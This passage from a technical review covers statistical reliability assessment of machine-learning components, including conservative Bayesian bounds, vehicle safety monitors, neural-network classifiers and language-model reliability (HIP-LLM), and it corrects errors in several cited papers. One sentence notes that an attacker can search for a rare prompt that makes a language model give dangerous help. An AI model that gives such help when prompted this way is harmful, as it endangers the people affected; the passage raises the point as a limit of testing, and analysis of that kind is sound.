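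The effect of clustering also depends on the type of claim. Salako and Zhao studied bounds on $q$ and left predictions of failure-free operation to later work. In Klotz's model, clustering hardly affects such predictions. After a success, the chance of surviving the next stretch depends on how often the system fails after a success, which the past record also measures. An assessor with a $P_0$ of 90% and 1,000 failure-free demands can therefore still be about 94% confident that the next 5,000 will be failure-free. Clustering thus affects confidence bootstrapping less than it affects claims about the failure rate, as long as the future resembles the past. That condition fails for a fleet that has driven only in easy traffic and then expands into hard traffic.

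### Supporting the assumption with test design and data

In a simulator, engineers can make test results independent by drawing each demand at random from the operational profile and restarting the software before each one. The argument then depends on the simulator, the sampling and the judgement of each output, which engineers can check separately.

Engineers can spread road-test miles over many cars, routes, seasons and times of day instead of running a few cars for long periods in the same place. In the traffic example, 3,000 miles chosen separately at random would restore the 5% chance of passing. Deliberately testing in hard traffic is even more efficient. If engineers already know that the car does not fail in easy traffic, 300 miles in hard traffic are as demanding a test as 3,000 randomly chosen miles, but engineers seldom know so clearly in advance which miles are hard.

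When failures are frequent enough, the data can reveal links between them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, checks for such links in 19 combinations of agent and test condition. The strongest correlation between the outcomes of consecutive missions was 0.055. The paper also calculates a *design effect*, the factor by which links between outcomes increase the number of tests needed for a given precision. The largest design effect, counting links between missions up to ten apart, was 1.15. This would widen the confidence intervals by about 7% and change none of the paper's comparisons.

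A check of this kind can miss correlation that lasts longer. In the traffic example, the correlation between neighbouring miles is only 0.009, and a check that compares miles up to ten apart gives a design effect of about 1.2. But the correlation persists for the whole 3,000-mile stretch, so the true design effect is about 28, and 3,000 miles provide roughly as much information as 107 independent ones. Klotz's model has the same weakness because it includes direct dependence only on the previous demand. Under that model, this car would have a 5% chance of passing the test, when the true chance is 90%.

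The check therefore has to cover at least as long a period as the conditions last, whether that is a rush hour or a winter. It also requires data that include failures. A long record without any can strengthen the suspicion of clustering, but the assessor cannot tell from it whether the successes come from clustering or from a very low failure rate. So for the rarest mishaps, the assessor has to look for clusters in more frequent events, such as near misses, and argue that the mishaps would follow the same pattern.

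## A vehicle classifier whose failure records lack detail

A self-driving car's safety monitor can fail in two ways. It can raise a *false alarm*, stepping in when the car's plan was safe, or it can *miss a danger* and let an unsafe plan go ahead. Logs often show that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure it was. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad found that this missing detail makes no difference when no failures have been recorded, but can make a very large difference after a single failure.

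### Turning logs into labelled decisions

In the example, the car's main software uses machine learning to propose a path. A separate monitor checks each proposal and allows it or intervenes, for example by switching to a simpler fallback system. Each check counts as one demand, however many camera images or lidar scans went into it. The assessor then selects the checks made with a single software version under one narrow set of conditions, such as dry city junctions in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second.

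An assessor has to decide what the monitor should have done on each check, using a rule fixed beforehand and ignoring the monitor's own score. The rule might be that the monitor should intervene only if the proposed path would break a stated safety condition. If the monitor allowed the path and nothing else interfered, the assessor can tell from what happened next whether it should have intervened. An intervention changes what happens next, and a safe stop does not show that the car needed to stop, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation.

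Waymo has done this for human interventions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving. Whenever a trained operator took over from the software, Waymo simulated what the car would have done without the operator. The paper reports 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of them only in simulation.

Such judgements can be delicate. These three checks come from an invented log that Salako and Muhammad use as an illustration:

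| Check | Distance to object | Closing speed | Monitor's decision | Correct decision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | intervene | intervene | correct |
| 420 | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | intervene | allow | false alarm |
| 422 | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | allow | intervene | missed danger |

In checks 419 and 420, the car is about 3.1 seconds from the object at its current closing speed, yet one intervention counts as necessary and the other as a false alarm. Other details of the situation may justify the difference, but a small error in the simulation could also produce it.

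### Four versions of the same assessment

Let $p_F$ be the probability that a random check ends in a false alarm, and $p_M$ the probability that it ends in a missed danger. The monitor's total failure probability is $q = p_F + p_M$, and the assessor wants to claim that $q$ is at most $b$. Both $p_F$ and $p_M$ are probabilities over all checks, so if one check in a million involves a danger and the monitor misses one danger in ten, $p_M$ is one in ten million.

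The assessor is 90% confident that $q$ meets an engineering target $\varepsilon$ of $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$. The assessor also states a lower limit, because no real classifier is perfect. The limit may apply only to the total $q$, or there may be separate limits for $p_F$ and $p_M$, each set at $10^{-15}$ in the example. Salako and Muhammad prove one theorem for each combination of belief and record:

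| | Lower limit on the total only | Separate lower limit for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of failures is known | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
| The type of each failure is known | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |

As in the road-testing example, the worst-case prior has two points. It puts 90% on whichever monitor that meets the target was least likely to produce the record, and 10% on whichever monitor that misses the bound was most likely to produce it. If $L_{\text{good}}$ and $L_{\text{bad}}$ are the probabilities of the record for these two monitors, and $a$ is the prior confidence of 90%, the guaranteed confidence is

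$$C = \frac{a\,L_{\text{good}}}{a\,L_{\text{good}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{bad}}}$$

The four theorems differ only in how they calculate the two probabilities. For $n$ checks with one failure of unknown type, a monitor produces the record with probability $q(1-q)^{n-1}$. If the assessor knows the failure was a false alarm, the probability is $p_F(1-q)^{n-1}$.

With no failures, the likelihood is $(1-q)^n$ in all four cases, as it is for road testing, so the required test length is the same. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in a bound 100 times weaker than the target needs 69 million correct checks, just as the car needed 69 million miles without a death. At ten checks a second, one car would complete them in 80 days of continuous driving.

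### What one failure costs

Suppose the monitor completes just enough correct checks to support 95% confidence in some bound, and then fails on the next one. The table shows how many more correct checks it needs to restore 95% confidence in the same bound. The figures follow from Theorems 2 and 4, which use the separate limits of $10^{-15}$.

| Correct checks before the failure | Bound they supported, as a multiple of the target | Further checks needed if the type is unknown | Further checks needed if the type is known |
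|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 100 | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 7.9 | 15 billion | 18 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.7 | 56 billion | 162 billion |
| 100 billion | 1.07 | 8.9 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 900 billion | 1.008 | 9.1 billion | 14 trillion |

Salako and Muhammad emphasise the case in the last row, where an assessor who knows the type needs about $10^{13}$ further checks, about 1,000 times as many as one who does not. But the gap is this wide only when the claimed bound almost equals the engineering target. For a bound 100 times weaker than the target, knowing the type increases the number of further checks by only about 6%.

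The gap comes from the good monitor in the worst-case prior. If the assessor doesn't know the type of failure, only this monitor's total failure probability matters. If that total is close to the lower limit, the failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad, but a long run of correct checks is strong evidence that it is good. If the total is right at the target, both kinds of evidence are weak, because the bad monitor fails only slightly more often than the good one.

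If the assessor knows that the failure was a false alarm, the worst-case prior can combine both disadvantages. Under that prior, the good monitor almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses dangers often enough that its total failure rate just meets the target. It fails nearly as often as the bad monitor, so correct checks barely distinguish the two. In the last row, however, the bad monitor is about 110,000 times as likely to raise a false alarm, and only a very long run of correct checks can outweigh that evidence.

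With a lower limit only on the total, as in Theorem 3, a single failure reduces guaranteed confidence to zero, and it stays there however many correct checks follow. The good monitor in the worst-case prior may then have a $p_F$ of exactly zero, so that all its failures are missed dangers. A false alarm proves that the real monitor is not like this, which eliminates the whole 90%. If the failure was a missed danger, the worst-case prior uses a good monitor that never misses one, with the same result.

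This assessor has already accepted that the monitor sometimes fails, unlike one who states only a belief in fault-freeness. But the assessor still lacks a reason to believe that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each of the two ways.

### When a conservative analysis is optimistic

Two assessors can start with the same beliefs, apply CBI correctly to the same monitor, and reach different conclusions after one failure. If their beliefs set a lower limit only on the total, the assessor whose log omits the type of failure can eventually return to 95% confidence, while the one who sees that it was a false alarm cannot guarantee any level of confidence.

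CBI finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the stated beliefs would give, but only for a particular record and statistical model. If the assessor adds detail to the record or changes the model, confidence can fall below that minimum.

When records don't give failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between false alarms and missed dangers, and reporting the lowest. This figure can never exceed the confidence from the coarse analysis because, for any single prior, the coarse confidence is a weighted average of the confidences for the possible splits, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

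Suppose that the monitor has failed twice and the assessor wants 95% confidence in a bound of twice the target. With separate lower limits of $10^{-15}$, the theorems give these requirements:

| What the assessor assumes about the two failures | Total checks needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (coarse analysis) | 110 billion |
| One false alarm and one missed danger | 113 billion |
| Two of the same type | 232 billion |

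The assessor should therefore require 232 billion checks, about twice as many as the coarse analysis suggests. If the assessor has a lower limit only on the total, the recommended minimum after any failure is zero.

Oddly, the assessor knows before opening the file that learning the type of failure will reduce the guarantee to zero, whichever type it was. No single prior could have this effect, because under any one prior the two possible results must average to the coarse figure. The zero after a false alarm comes from a prior in which good monitors never raise false alarms, and the zero after a missed danger comes from one in which they never miss dangers.

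If the types are permanently lost, the coarse figure is therefore still a valid minimum given what the assessor knows. Taking the lowest result over all splits addresses a different risk, that the claim would fail if someone later recovered the missing detail. An assessor can most clearly be accused of optimism if they could look up the types and don't.

### Popov's comparison of operating conditions

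Peter Popov, who works at the same research centre as Salako and Muhammad, had already challenged CBI's claim to be conservative. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025), he objects that the usual analysis of road testing, which he calls a *black-box* model, treats all miles alike. His *white-box* model divides driving into operating conditions, such as different kinds of road and weather, each with its own accident rate and share of the miles. The assessor updates these rates and shares from the driving record.

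In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The rates in the table are expected accidents per 1,000 miles, calculated from his priors and mileages.

| Condition | Share of miles expected before | Rate before | Miles driven | Share expected after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 25% | 1.2 |
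| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 18% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 13% | 2.1 |

The accident rate falls in every condition, but the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles because the cars spent far more of their time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous. The model therefore predicts that future driving will also include more of condition 1, a change that a black-box model cannot represent.

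Popov then compared the confidence each method gives that the overall rate is at most one accident per 1,000 miles. Before the test, confidence was 2.83%. After 500 miles without an accident, it rose to 5.37% with the black-box model and a complete prior, stayed at 2.83% with CBI and fell to 2.3% with the white-box model. CBI's result was therefore slightly more optimistic than the white-box model's.

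Popov also reports CBI results of 53.6% and 92.6% for bounds of two and three accidents per 1,000 miles, but these are too high. For both bounds, he set the good car's rate at one per 1,000, although his prior probabilities are only for the rate being below two or below three. The 92.6% exceeds the 91.2% from the complete black-box prior, but CBI should never give more confidence than a prior that fits the same beliefs. With the good car's rate set at each bound, CBI gives 41.2% and 82.1%, the same confidence as before the test. The white-box model gives less, 36.1% and 76.3%, so his conclusion still holds.

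His other complaint is that CBI is far too harsh once accidents occur. If the cars have two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI's confidence in the bound of one per 1,000 drops from 2.83% to about one in 750,000. Yet under the prior, the assessor expected at least one accident over that distance. The cause is again the lower limit, here one accident in 100,000 miles. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) called the method too "brittle" for practical use.

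### The reply, and what it leaves open

Salako and Muhammad answer that the guarantee never covered this comparison, because the white-box model is a different statistical model and uses a more detailed record of where the cars drove. They argue that CBI would have been conservative by comparison if it had included the operating conditions. This is true by definition, as long as the beliefs given to CBI are consistent with Popov's prior, because CBI would then search a set of priors that contains his.

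But they demonstrate the point with types of failure instead of reworking Popov's example, so they do not show how low the guarantee would be or whether it would still be useful. They also concede his practical point that an assessor who treats all miles alike may report a "conservative" figure that a more detailed analysis would lower.

The white-box figure may also be wrong. It treats the test miles as a sample of future driving, and in this example the prior view of the shares carries the weight of only 100 miles of data, so the 500 new miles outweigh it five to one. If engineers sent the cars into condition 1 because it is difficult, the test miles aren't evidence of how often customers will drive there. With the original shares, the expected overall rate falls by 15% instead of rising.

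The two models also make opposite assumptions about whether evidence from one condition applies to others. In Popov's white-box model, good driving in one condition is no evidence about any other, while in a black-box model, a mile in one condition counts equally for all of them. Good driving in sunshine is presumably some evidence about driving in rain, but weaker evidence than good driving in rain. Popov acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption and leaves partial dependence to future work. He used invented examples because he knew of no public data from real vehicles that was detailed enough.

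### From wrong decisions to crashes

Salako and Muhammad chose their target for the monitor as an illustration rather than deriving it from the risk of a crash. At 25 miles per hour and ten checks a second, a car makes about 1,440 checks per mile, so the target allows one wrong decision about every 6.4 million miles. Whether that is safe enough depends on how often a wrong decision leads to a crash, which they do not estimate. The monitor may detect a missed danger on its next check, a tenth of a second later, but a false alarm could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

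The claim also limits only the sum of the two failure probabilities, so a monitor could meet it even if nearly all its failures were missed dangers, which are usually more serious than false alarms. Salako and Muhammad say the method can be extended to support separate claims about how well the monitor detects danger and how well it avoids false alarms.

The theorems assume that every label is correct. If reviewers noticed only half of the monitor's failures, it would need twice as many apparently correct checks to justify the same confidence. Counting a correct check as a failure can have a much larger effect. After 69 million correct checks, one necessary intervention wrongly labelled as a false alarm would add 1.5 billion checks to the test, or reduce the guarantee to zero if the assessor has a lower limit only on the total.

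A monitor that exactly meets the target fails about once in nine billion checks. If the labelling process wrongly recorded a failure even once in a billion checks, false entries would outnumber real failures by about nine to one.

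## A neural-network classifier and the evidence for its prior

The assessor of the vehicle's safety monitor began 90% confident that the monitor was wrong at most about once in nine billion checks. If the monitor is a neural network, nobody can get that confidence by comparing its code with a specification, because its behaviour comes from training on labelled examples.

### Why the error rate is unlikely to be zero

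For simple protection software, an assessor can give some probability $P_0$ to there being no faults at all. This is much harder to defend for a classifier. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, split a classifier's error rate into three parts:

$$q = \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error} + \text{Bayes error}$$

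The *estimation error* is how much worse the trained network is than the best network with the same architecture. The *approximation error* is how much worse that best network is than the best possible classifier. The *Bayes error* is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which can be above zero because the same image can deserve different labels. Suppose 1% of images are so blurred that one person in ten would label them differently from the other nine. Even the best possible classifier, which gives the majority's answer, is wrong on a tenth of those images, so its error rate is at least 0.1%. A classifier with that error rate has only a 37% chance of classifying 1,000 images without a mistake.

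Assessors of learned components therefore often rule out $q = 0$ by assuming a small positive lower limit on $q$, as Salako and Muhammad did for the vehicle classifier. As in the road-testing example, the limit matters most after a failure.

If the mishap is defined as missing a plainly visible pedestrian, the blurred images no longer count and the limit may be far lower than 0.1%. The developers would still have no argument that it is exactly zero.

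Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing $P_0$ with confidence that the estimation and approximation errors are both zero, so that $q$ equals the Bayes error. They regard this as the aim of all the work on a safety-critical network, much as conventional developers aim for software without faults. To use this substitute, an assessor would have to know the Bayes error and have reason to think the network had reached it. They cite research into whether training can find the best possible settings for a network, but "best" there means best on the training examples, and a network can handle those almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

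### Turning verification into a prior

Their proposal is to derive a partial prior from evidence about the network's development, then use CBI to combine it with a record of operational tests. The prior can be confidence that $q$ is below some bound, a limit on the average value of $q$, or confidence that the network would pass a given number of tests.

Zhao and colleagues match each stage of development to a part of the error. Preparing the data gives some idea of the Bayes error, choosing the architecture affects the approximation error, and training reduces the estimation error. They admit it is hard to say by how much. They show how to obtain a number for only one stage, the analysis of the finished network, which uses *robustness verification*.

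A network is robust around an image if small changes to the image do not alter its classification. Verification tools can sometimes prove this for every change up to a given size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with inputs that lie on a line. The tool proves that the classification stays the same across a short stretch around each known example. If the examples are classified correctly, the network can be wrong only outside the verified stretches. If inputs are also equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, the share of the line outside those stretches is an upper bound, $\varepsilon$, on the error rate.

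Suppose that the stretches cover 99.9% of the line, which makes $\varepsilon$ 0.001. The assessor may still doubt the assumptions. There may be a 4% chance that the tool has a bug, a 3% chance that some inputs near an example deserve a different label, and a 3% chance that real inputs are distributed differently. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 10%, whether or not they are related, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident in the bound:

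$$P(q \le 0.001) \ge 1 - (0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03) = 0.90$$

This is the kind of partial prior that CBI needs. With it, the assessor needs 83 operational tests without an error to be 95% confident that the network is wrong on at most 1 in 100 inputs, compared with 299 in the classical calculation. The tests have to be new, because if the developers had already used the same examples to choose or verify the network, the assessor would be counting the evidence twice.

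After that, the tests come from operation. Zhao and colleagues envisage deploying a system under restrictions while there is little evidence and relaxing them as confidence grows, which is close to confidence bootstrapping. They assume the network stays frozen, since retraining would change $q$. They also report a belief that dependence between successive tests matters little when failures are rare, but Salako and Zhao later showed that even a slight belief in clustering can matter a great deal.

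The example on a line does not carry over to images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. Even if a tool could verify, around every training image, a region spanning 60% of each pixel's brightness range, these regions would together cover less than one part in $10^{169}$ of all possible images, so $\varepsilon$ would be practically 1. Nearly all possible images are noise that no camera will record. An assessor can therefore use robustness as evidence only after estimating which images the network will receive in use.

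### Adding up errors cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues worked on this problem for SOLITUDE, a project on autonomous underwater vehicles funded by the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), they say their model supplies the prior knowledge that the road-testing study of self-driving cars needed but did not show how to obtain.

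The model divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. As with types of road scenario, the overall error rate $q$ is the sum of $t_i q_i$ over all cells, where $t_i$ is the probability that real use falls in cell $i$ and $q_i$ is the proportion of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in the unit square. Each point has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

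**Choosing the cells.** Each cell has to be small enough that every point in it has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that real images with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart. In the square, the smallest such distance in the data was 0.004013, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

**Estimating use.** *Kernel density estimation* places a smooth bump on each known data point and adds the bumps together. The height of the total over a cell gives $t_i$. This step doesn't require labels, so a company could use large amounts of raw operating data.

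They estimate each cell's error rate by drawing random points in the cell and counting how often the network is wrong. The correct label comes from any labelled data point in the cell. If the cell has none, they take a majority vote of the network's own answers. If the cell contains points with different labels, they conservatively set its error rate to 1.

The network's labels have to be correct as well as stable. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust, but it mislabels every image that doesn't show a dog.

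**Combining the estimates.** They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products. Treating all the estimates as independent, they calculate the variance of the total as

$$V(q) = \sum_i \left[\hat q_i^{\,2}\, V(t_i) + \hat t_i^{\,2}\, V(q_i) + V(t_i)\,V(q_i)\right]$$

where the hats mark the estimates. The upper limit, with 97.5% confidence, is the estimated $q$ plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

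The table gives their results for the original points and for two further sets, one with sparse training data and one with dense.

| Data | Errors on the test set | Estimated error rate | Published upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the original example, weighting all cells equally would give an estimate of only 0.298%. The network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, which runs through the middle of the square, where the data are densest. Weighting cells by use therefore correctly raises the estimate.

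The gap between the estimates and the test errors is more worrying. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real use. If so, the error rate on the test set is a fair estimate of $q$. Yet that rate is nearly four times the model's upper limit in the original example and almost ten times the limit in the sparse one. They attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, but the method itself could also explain much of the gap.

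In an empty cell, the majority vote defaults to the network's own prediction, so the model counts the network as correct there even if it is wrong throughout the cell. The sparse set, which presumably has the most empty cells, has the largest gap. The smoothing may also matter, because the bumps have a width of 0.2, a fifth of the square's width, and can spread weight away from the crowded region where the errors are.

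The method also repeats an error that CBI was designed to avoid. If 1,000 random points in a cell produce no mistakes, the method estimates an error rate of zero with zero variance, although the classical calculation would still allow a rate of up to 0.3%.

The published upper limits do not follow from the published variances. For the original example, the published variance is 0.000004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and an upper limit of about 0.88%. The published limit of 0.490% is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Before using such a limit as $\varepsilon$ in a prior, an assessor should explain why the test set shows more errors than the limit implies.

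### From points in a square to cameras

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nobody can examine every cell for images. For MNIST and for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Dong and colleagues trained another network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated how common each kind of image was in this compressed form, then tested the classifier on slightly, randomly altered copies of a sample of the original images. Testing took 6.74 seconds per CIFAR10 image, so all 50,000 training images would take almost four days.

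This version leaves out the empty cells because it samples only the neighbourhoods of images already collected. A kind of image missing from the data therefore contributes nothing to the estimated error rate. The calculation also ignores uncertainty about how common each neighbourhood is and about its error rate, on the assumption that sampling is the main source of uncertainty.

For MNIST, the weighted estimate of the error rate was much lower than the plain average over neighbourhoods, because a few kinds of image carried most of the weight. The estimate was also less stable, and its upper limit was looser. The weighting made less difference for CIFAR10, whose images were more evenly spread.

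The paper also compares ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which includes slightly altered images that fool the network. Adversarial training reduced the estimated error rate on CIFAR10, but raised the error rate on the ordinary test set from 8.5% to 16.3%. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 0.13% of its training images, so near-perfect accuracy on training images is poor evidence that the estimation error is zero.

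The main case study was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks by itself. A neural network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues traced how a wrong label could lead to erratic steering and a collision, to show how reliable the network needs to be for a given level of risk. They wanted to base the acceptable risk on the record of human divers and remote operators, but data on their performance may be lacking. Each camera image consisted of 196,608 numbers, which they compressed to eight. Adversarial training again improved the estimated reliability.

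In a trial with a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training reduced the network's accuracy too much. Its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, dropped from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can make the network less reliable overall.

These studies cover only whether the network names an object correctly. A vehicle also has to locate the object, detect it in time and track it, and Dong and colleagues leave those tasks to future work. Even for naming, the estimates are far from what a car would need. The 0.49% limit for points in a square is about 45 million times the error rate that Salako and Muhammad's vehicle classifier was supposed to meet.

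### Estimating how the network will be used

Both proposals depend on the operational profile, and training data are a poor guide to it. Developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each kind of object so that the network learns them all, even if some are a thousand times as common as others on the road.

A small mistake in the profile can have a large effect. Suppose a sign classifier is wrong on one image in 1,000 in clear weather, one in 100 in rain and one in ten in snow. If 90% of real images come from clear weather, 9% from rain and 1% from snow, the overall error rate is

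$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.09 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0028$$

If the true shares are 3% snow and 88% clear weather, the error rate is 0.0048, about 70% higher, though the network has not changed.

Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with experts' help, using records from similar products, or generating the missing kinds of image. The vehicle can also update the estimate during operation, with a statistical alarm to flag sudden changes. They think this is easiest for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving. But a rare situation may be absent from those records too, and a generated image of it shows only what its makers thought to include. Preparing the data can also change the profile. In the underwater study, the researchers removed images with more than one object before choosing the size of the neighbourhoods, although a real vehicle will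 often see several objects at once.

### Asking experts for the number

Someone has to judge how much to trust the evidence. Zhao and colleagues call this an open challenge and point to *expert elicitation*, the structured questioning of people who know the subject. Asking "out of 100 networks built and verified like this one, how many would be wrong more than once in 1,000 inputs?" is more useful than asking "how safe is the network?" The interviewer can also ask about each assumption separately, as in the example with the verification tool.

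Psychologists have found that such answers go wrong in several ways. People tend to be overconfident, so the truth falls outside their ranges more often than they expect. They stay too close to the first number they hear, which might be the developer's own target. They judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, so an unfamiliar kind of failure seems less likely than it is. An engineer who has spent years on the network may also want it to pass. To limit these effects, an interviewer can question experts separately, ask why the network might be worse than expected before asking for a probability, and test the experts on questions whose answers are known.

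Translating the answer into mathematics can introduce further errors. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an expert who thinks that a model answers between 80% and 90% of reasoning tasks correctly. They represent this belief with a family of curves, each defined by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, with an average of $a/(a+b)$. They let $a$ vary from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4, and state that the average then lies between 0.8 and 0.9. But $a = 8$ and $b = 4$ give 0.67, which is below the expert's range. Keeping $b$ at 2 would have given the intended range. A simple check is to show the expert what the chosen numbers imply and ask whether they still agree.

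In a *sensitivity analysis*, the assessor repeats the calculation with different priors to see whether the decision changes. The table shows this analysis for the network, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and a claim that the network is wrong at most once in 100 inputs.

| Prior confidence that $q$ is at most 0.001 | After 100 tests without an error | After 500 tests without an error |
|---|---|---|
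| 50% | 71% | 98.9% |
| 70% | 85% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

If the regulator requires 95% confidence, then after 100 tests the decision depends entirely on whether the expert said 70% or 90%. After 500 tests, the decision is the same even if the expert said only 50%. For a claim of one error in 100 million, nobody can run enough tests to reach that point, so testing doesn't reduce the influence of the expert's number.

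### The objection that the number is only an opinion

Stating a prior as a number lets others challenge it and lets the assessor calculate what would follow if it were wrong. A critic can object that a prior of 90% is an opinion written as a number, and that putting it through a theorem makes it look like a measurement. Zhao and colleagues reply that every decision based on a safety case requires judging how far to trust a claim, whether or not anyone writes down a number. A regulator who approves a network because its developers "followed good practice" has also decided that the remaining doubt is small enough, without saying how small.

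That is a good reason to state the number, but to judge whether it is right, the assessor needs a record of how often similar judgements turned out to be correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting data on networks developed in similar ways. Such a record would be easier to build for classifiers than for reactor software, because testers can measure an error rate of one in 1,000 images within days. If experts gave bounds for 50 networks with 90% confidence in each, about five networks should turn out to be worse than their bounds. If 20 did, assessors should give much less weight to the next claim of 90% confidence.

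Such a record would show how well experts judge error rates of around one in 1,000. It would provide little evidence of how well they judge rates of around one in a billion, because no one could check those judgements against outcomes.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework for making convincing safety claims about AI-based systems in vehicles. It adapts and extends two existing standards to apply to AI components.

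ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the safety work must be. The standard requires evidence about individual software components, including safety requirements and tests of each unit, so a company cannot rely only on the mileage of the whole car.

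ISO 21448 covers systems that can be dangerous without any malfunction. For example, a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may be running exactly as its developers built it. The standard calls for measures in design, verification and validation, and for further work after the vehicle enters operation.

A company following ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has to connect evidence about the learned component to a claim about the vehicle's safety. A CBI calculation could be part of that argument, but the company would still have to justify the prior.

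### Language models

A large language model is also a trained network, but it fails so often on ordinary tasks that the prior soon matters little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a method for estimating the probability that a model will complete its next $n$ tasks without failing. Earlier statistical methods relied on a benchmark being representative of real use, but HIP-LLM lets the assessor specify the mix of tasks.

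HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into smaller areas. Success in one area of coding raises confidence in other areas of coding, but not in reasoning. Like CBI, HIP-LLM uses many possible priors, but it includes only those with a particular mathematical shape and reports the highest and lowest results among them. Its lowest result can therefore be more optimistic than the worst case that CBI would find.

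A coin gives a simple example of such a range. Suppose it lands heads three times in ten flips, and the assessor's prior is worth between one and three imaginary heads and between one and three imaginary tails. The estimated chance of heads then lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43. (The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38.)

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading test, BoolQ, but only 55% on the other, RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The table shows how their overall reliability in reading depends on the mix of questions.

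| Share of RACE-H questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 87% |
| 52% | 87% | 72% |
| 90% | 85% | 59% |

A user whose questions resemble BoolQ would find the two models almost equally reliable, while one whose questions resemble RACE-H would find GPT-4o much worse.

When the four tests are weighted by size, as in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on about 81% of tasks, so it has only about a 12% chance of completing ten in a row. For GPT-4o, the figures are about 68% and 2%. The paper reports a success rate of 80% to 87% for all four models, which is inconsistent with its own test scores for GPT-4o.

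Allowing for different priors does not correct a wrong operational profile. In one simulation, the true success rate was 58.6%, but the researchers estimated it using a mix of tasks based on data set sizes instead of the true mix. HIP-LLM and three simpler Bayesian methods all underestimated the rate by about the same amount. HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, and those of the simpler methods from 57.3% to 57.5%.

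Language models also fit the assumptions behind these calculations less well. A reactor protection system has failed if it does not shut down the reactor when it should. A language model often has no specification, and two experts may disagree about whether an answer is a failure. HIP-LLM takes the definition of failure and the scoring as given. An automatic scorer that makes one mistake in 1,000 cannot support a claim of one failure in a million, because its mistakes can outnumber the real failures, as labelling errors can for a very reliable vehicle classifier.

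People use a language model differently as they discover what it can do, so last year's mix of tasks may not represent next year's. An attacker does not follow an operational profile. If one prompt in a billion makes the model give dangerous help, a random sample of prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat resistance to attack as a security issue, which needs a separate analysis.

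Independence is a reasonable assumption only if each task starts in a fresh session. HIP-LLM counts a whole task as one demand, even if it takes many related prompts, just as an assessor can count a whole car trip as one. But if the model keeps a memory between tasks, an error saved during one task can affect later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools, and say these agents need a different kind of model.

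## A learned controller guarded by a simpler monitor

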